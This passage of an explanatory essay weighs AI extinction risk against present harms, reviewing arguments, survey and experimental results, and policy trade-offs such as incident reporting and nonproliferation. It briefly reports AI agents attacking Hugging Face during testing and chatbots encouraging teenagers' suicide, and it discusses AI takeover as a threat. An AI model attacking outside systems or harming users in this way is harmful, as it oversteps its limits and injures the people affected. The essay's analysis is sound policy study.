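Jones cites a similar result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. This supports extra caution about extinction, the clearest irreversible loss, and also caution about some social changes. A country can retrain workers after a bad decade, but restoring independent courts may be much harder once a government controls the police with AI. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is irreversible for its victims, although the survivors might rebuild their institutions within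 a few generations.

Waiting also does irreversible harm. The median LEAP expert expects 1.15 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, and people who die during a delay don't benefit from later cures. Delay is also worthless if nobody learns from it. In the example, a developer who knew no more after five years would face an expected value of 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 800 = −8, and would have done better to release the system at the start.

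## Do the two concerns compete, and which measures serve both?

The two concerns compete for some things, such as researchers' careers and legislators' time, but there is little evidence that talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. Several measures reduce both dangers. The hardest conflict is over who should have access to powerful AI, because limiting access to a few could prevent misuse but would give those few a great deal of power.

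### Three views about what to do first

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. It accepts that AI already does serious harm, for example through chatbots that have encouraged emotionally dependent teenagers to kill themselves, and it wants many people to work on such problems. But it expects the dangers to grow as AI improves, and thinks it's worth preparing for a very rapid transformation of society even if the chance of one is only about 10%. It also thinks people often don't have to choose between the two concerns. For example, research on making AI systems do what people want could help prevent a future AI takeover and stop today's systems from discriminating.

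In the 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers argue for putting present harms first, such as mass surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers. One of the four is a vice president at Google. They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence very unlikely, partly because AI depends on people for chips and electricity. Before AI could do without people, they would have to automate everything from mining to chip-making, and they could stop at any point. The essay compares the danger to an asteroid strike, which is possible but gets little money because other problems are more pressing. But scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids far better than the risk from AI.

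Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, by the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023), argues that people who let algorithms decide whom to hire or what to watch get less practice at judging for themselves, and that students who no longer write essays may not learn to think critically. Eisikovits expects humanity to survive these losses but to live less fully, and he thinks fears of a cataclysm obscure them. He dismissed a cataclysm partly on the grounds that AI was far from being able to plan the steps towards a goal, which is hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack was nowhere near a catastrophe, though, and it doesn't affect his point about judgement.

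Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to ignore estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, set out an alternative in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI may transform society as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around it. If AI is similar, Narayanan and Kapoor think inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy are far more important than a rogue system. They admit they could be wrong, so they recommend resilience, improving society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, whatever the cause.

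*AI as Normal Technology* describes its forecast as the median outcome. That isn't enough to decide how much to worry about catastrophe, because someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance also expects the median future to be free of it. The paper also attributes AI's risks mainly to deployment, whereas the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. But some of its policies may be right even if its forecast is wrong. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike anything before it. It nevertheless accepts that the paper's policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more important.

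### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that it does, but usually in interviews and opinion pieces that don't spell out the reasoning. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
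2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

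The second premise fails if attention to one danger can increase attention to the other. Swoboda and colleagues think this often happens, though they accept that some distraction may occur. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction, so a developer with a limited safety budget would have to choose between the two goals.

The researchers' examples show that governments can act on present harms while people talk about extinction, but they don't rule out that governments would have done more without that talk. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023 and so has a stake in the debate.

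Richards and colleagues make a simpler version of the argument, which doesn't depend on hype or executives' motives. They argue that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and researchers can't study everything, so making extinction risk a global priority must take attention from other problems. This is true, but the attention needn't come from AI's present harms. It could come from tax reform or transport, and Richards and colleagues themselves say that the extinction debate draws politicians' attention to AI safety.

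They also claim that prioritising extinction risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, while prioritising known harms has no such drawback. Limited attention can't explain this asymmetry, because a committee that spends an hour on deepfakes also loses that hour for bioweapons. Their better reason is that rules written for a hypothetical superintelligence may not suit the systems people use now.

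### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about other harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

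Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | February | May | June |
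| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. After the researchers adjusted for this, only the rise of 0.18 remained significant.

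The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated more statements. Judging by its reported P-value, the June result has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a small fall is still possible.

In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments can't prove that, because participants read five headlines once, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while a research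 funder has to divide a limited budget among applicants.

Talking about present harms may be the better way to get people to care about AI risk in general, even for campaigners whose main fear is extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, found that public concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They also report that campaigns about extinction haven't led to lasting public engagement.

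### Money, staff and laws

Few people work to prevent an AI catastrophe. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. 80,000 Hours's own estimate is higher because the analysis covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. By comparison, the environmental charity Nature Conservancy employs 3,000–4,000 people and the World Health Organization more than 8,000.

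So few people work on extinction risk from AI that the field can't have taken many away from work on social harms. But a small field could still attract a large share of the specialists who would otherwise study, say, algorithmic bias. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it were still receiving money. This is some evidence that concern about extinction hasn't distracted from social harms, although funding might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction. A better test would compare funders that started supporting work on extinction with similar funders that didn't.

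Legislators haven't ignored present harms either. Narayanan and Kapoor report that US state legislators introduced 700 bills related to AI in 2024 and passed dozens of them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), they point out that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both sides support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame procedures and opportunities to block decisions that have built up over decades. If the government doesn't adopt even the measures both sides want, competition between the two concerns can't be the main obstacle.

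### What AI safety leaders would fund

People who work on existential risk don't all want more money for preventing a machine takeover. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and researchers they had invited, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

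The survey also asked whether the field should spend more or less on each danger, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The highest average, +0.78, was for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more spending on this. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, mainly because of respondents who expect AGI after 2032. Respondents could choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular, while only 15% chose technical safety research.

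Respondents may consider misaligned AI important despite its score of −0.14, since they may think it already gets enough money. The question was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have been dividing a fixed budget, while others may have imagined a growing one and asked for more of everything.

The sample wasn't neutral either. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and had recommended essays promoting work on human takeover. An organiser accepted that the event had attracted people worried about existential risk, but said many of them had probably answered before reading the essays.

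The respondents asked for more work on a political danger rather than on rogue AI, which may seem surprising for a group chosen for its interest in existential risk. But they were dividing resources among existential risks, so the survey doesn't show whether they would give up any of those resources to help people who lose their jobs.

### Sorting the measures

The table sorts some proposed measures by their likely effect on each danger.

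| Measure | Effect on catastrophe | Effect on social harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Regulators learn about near misses | Regulators learn how often ordinary products fail people |
| Outside evaluation | Testers can find dangerous abilities before release | Testers can find bias, manipulation and unreliable products |
| Slower development | More time for safety research and defences | More time for schools, employers and courts to adapt |
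| Screening of DNA orders | Engineered pandemics become harder to cause | Little |
| Wage insurance and retraining | Little direct effect | Losing a job does less damage |
| Limiting powerful AI to a few developers | Fewer people can misuse it | Wealth and power become more concentrated |
| Open release of models | More people can misuse them | More people share the power and can study the models |

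#### Measures that help with both

The EU's AI Act requires AI providers to report some incidents and lets European regulators share what they learn with their US counterparts. But in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the legal think tank LawAI warns that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act with its purpose in mind. LawAI sees the same risk in the RubyGems incident of May 2026 and the breach of an Australian government health portal that June.

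Reporting works better for sudden harms than for slow ones. No company will file a report when a firm hires fewer trainees or a teenager sees less of her friends. Governments also need surveys and payroll records to notice those changes.

Outside evaluators may find problems that a developer has missed or does not want to publicise. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already recognised. Independent testing in real hospitals is a good way to catch such errors. Testing models for dangerous abilities would also give hospitals and power companies time to fix weaknesses before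 attackers can use the same models. But no test before release can show how millions of people will change their habits afterwards.

Slower development gives people more time to prepare, and LEAP's forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe by shortening that time. But extra time helps only if people use it, and 80,000 Hours notes that about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement. A slowdown could also backfire if only the most careful developers joined it and others overtook them.

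Slowing AI development would probably do less to protect jobs than to prevent a catastrophe if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. They think AI's effects on work depend mostly on how quickly organisations adopt it, and companies could spend years adopting the models they already have. A slowdown would also delay medical benefits.

#### Measures that mainly help with one

A person who has instructions from a chatbot would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to cause a pandemic. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which makes an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. This works only if attackers can't buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening would do almost nothing about unemployment or loneliness.

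**Wage insurance** pays workers part of the difference if they lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. For example, if someone who earned $60,000 finds a new job at $40,000, a scheme that covers half the loss would pay her $10,000 a year for a limited time. It could pay her whether she lost the job because of AI or a recession, so officials wouldn't have to determine the cause for each claim. Retraining is riskier because someone has to predict which jobs will last, and the 2013 automation estimates show how hard that is.

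Screening and wage insurance compete only for public money, so choosing between them means comparing how much good the next dollar would do in each. If Kasirzadeh is right that accumulated social damage can make a later shock catastrophic, wage insurance also helps a little to prevent catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also think fair labour markets and a free press are worth protecting whatever AI turns out to be.

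#### Measures that trade one danger for another

Governments could limit misuse by licensing developers, banning the open release of powerful models or restricting exports of chips. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach **nonproliferation**, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It reduces the number of people who could do great harm and makes the rest easier to monitor.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose that 100 groups have access to a dangerous model, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it over ten years. The chance that at least one does so is

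1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

If only three groups have access, the chance falls to about 0.3%. But each of the three now has a large advantage over everyone else. If each has a 2% chance of using it to take lasting political power, the chance that at least one tries and succeeds is

1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 5.9%

If the two outcomes are equally bad and nobody could seize power while 100 groups had access, the restriction is worthwhile. But if the 2% were 4%, the chance of a seizure would be 11.5% and the restriction would do more harm than good. The danger of concentrated power therefore matters even to someone who cares only about existential catastrophe.

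Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions would prevent misuse for long. The methods for building AI are widely known and openly available models are only months behind the best ones, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Keeping the restrictions effective could require governments to control more and more research. Reliance on a few models would also create shared weaknesses, as widespread use of Microsoft Windows did in the 2000s, allowing computer worms to spread widely. Richards and colleagues add that limits on open release could make it harder to inspect AI systems and to prevent monopolies.

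The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This shows that governments can overestimate the danger of a useful tool, but it's weak evidence about AI, because encryption can't help anyone design a pathogen.

One compromise is to restrict a new model for a few months while hospitals, power companies and software developers use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limited access might help in the short run. But deciding who gets early access is itself a form of power, as the US government showed when it cut off foreigners from two Anthropic models.

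In the longer run, Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open models and more competition. They acknowledge that both could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and want governments to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government that had allowed open release could stop only future releases. Restrictions are easier to reverse in principle, but a company or government that gained power from them may refuse to give them up.
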